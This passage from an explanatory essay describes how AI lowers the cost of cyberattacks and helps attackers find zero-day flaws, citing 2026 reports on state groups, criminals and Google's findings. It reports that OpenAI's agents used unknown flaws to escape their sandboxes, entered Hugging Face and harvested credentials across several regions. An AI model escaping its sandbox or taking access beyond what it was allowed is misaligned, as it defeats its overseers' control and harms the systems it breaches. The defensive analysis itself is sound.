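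AI has mainly lowered the cost of an attack, while the payoff from each victim has stayed about the same. As an invented example, suppose that a break-in takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and has a one in twenty chance of earning a $50,000 ransom. It costs $4,000 and brings in $2,500 on average, so it isn't worth attempting. If AI does 85% of the work and runs on a stolen key, so that the attacker doesn't pay for it, the cost falls to $600 and the attack becomes profitable. Anthropic also argues that cheaper attacks put previously marginal targets at risk. As far as the published accounts show, the $6.3 billion theft from Binance does not fit this pattern, because it depended on months of deception by people.

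Speed also weakens defences that depend on the attacker being slow. The Russian-speaking spies had agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products could no longer detect it. Malware makers used to need days or weeks to rework a piece of malware once it was detected. Some companies take far longer than that to fix weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems, as Verizon's data show. A company might once have avoided an intrusion despite such delays because few people were looking for these weaknesses.

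### Flaws that nobody had found before

Several of the 2026 reports describe AI finding flaws that the software's maker does not know about, which used to take scarce expertise. An attack on such a flaw is called a zero-day. OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws to leave their sandboxes and to enter Hugging Face. The Hunan group found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. In one month, one of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment. The French-speaking activist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites.

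In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believes criminals developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), it bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but their mistakes in implementing it probably hindered them. Google told the tool's maker, which has issued a patch.

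The headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says that Google stopped the attack before it started, but Google says only that it may have. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* explains that the flaw was a fixed assumption in the program's logic about what to trust, and that older automated tools might miss it. If so, AI is finding flaws that those tools miss, as well as finding the usual ones faster.

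The flaws in these cases are ordinary in the sense that most are of familiar kinds, but no patch was available for them, so a successful attack does not show that the company was careless. As more attackers use AI to look for flaws, a growing share of harm could come from flaws that do not involve prompt injection and that victims could not have fixed in time.

However, an unknown flaw was rarely enough on its own. OpenAI's agents started with credentials that people had exposed, and the Hunan group entered some of its victims' systems with weak or stolen passwords. Someone who bypasses a second login check usually still needs the password. The WordPress flaw is an exception because it let the activist create an administrator account without any valid credentials.

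After the agents entered Hugging Face, they spread from the first server to several groups of servers and collected credentials for databases, code and cloud services in four regions. Hugging Face could not have patched flaws it did not know about, but narrower credentials on each server would have left the agents less to collect.
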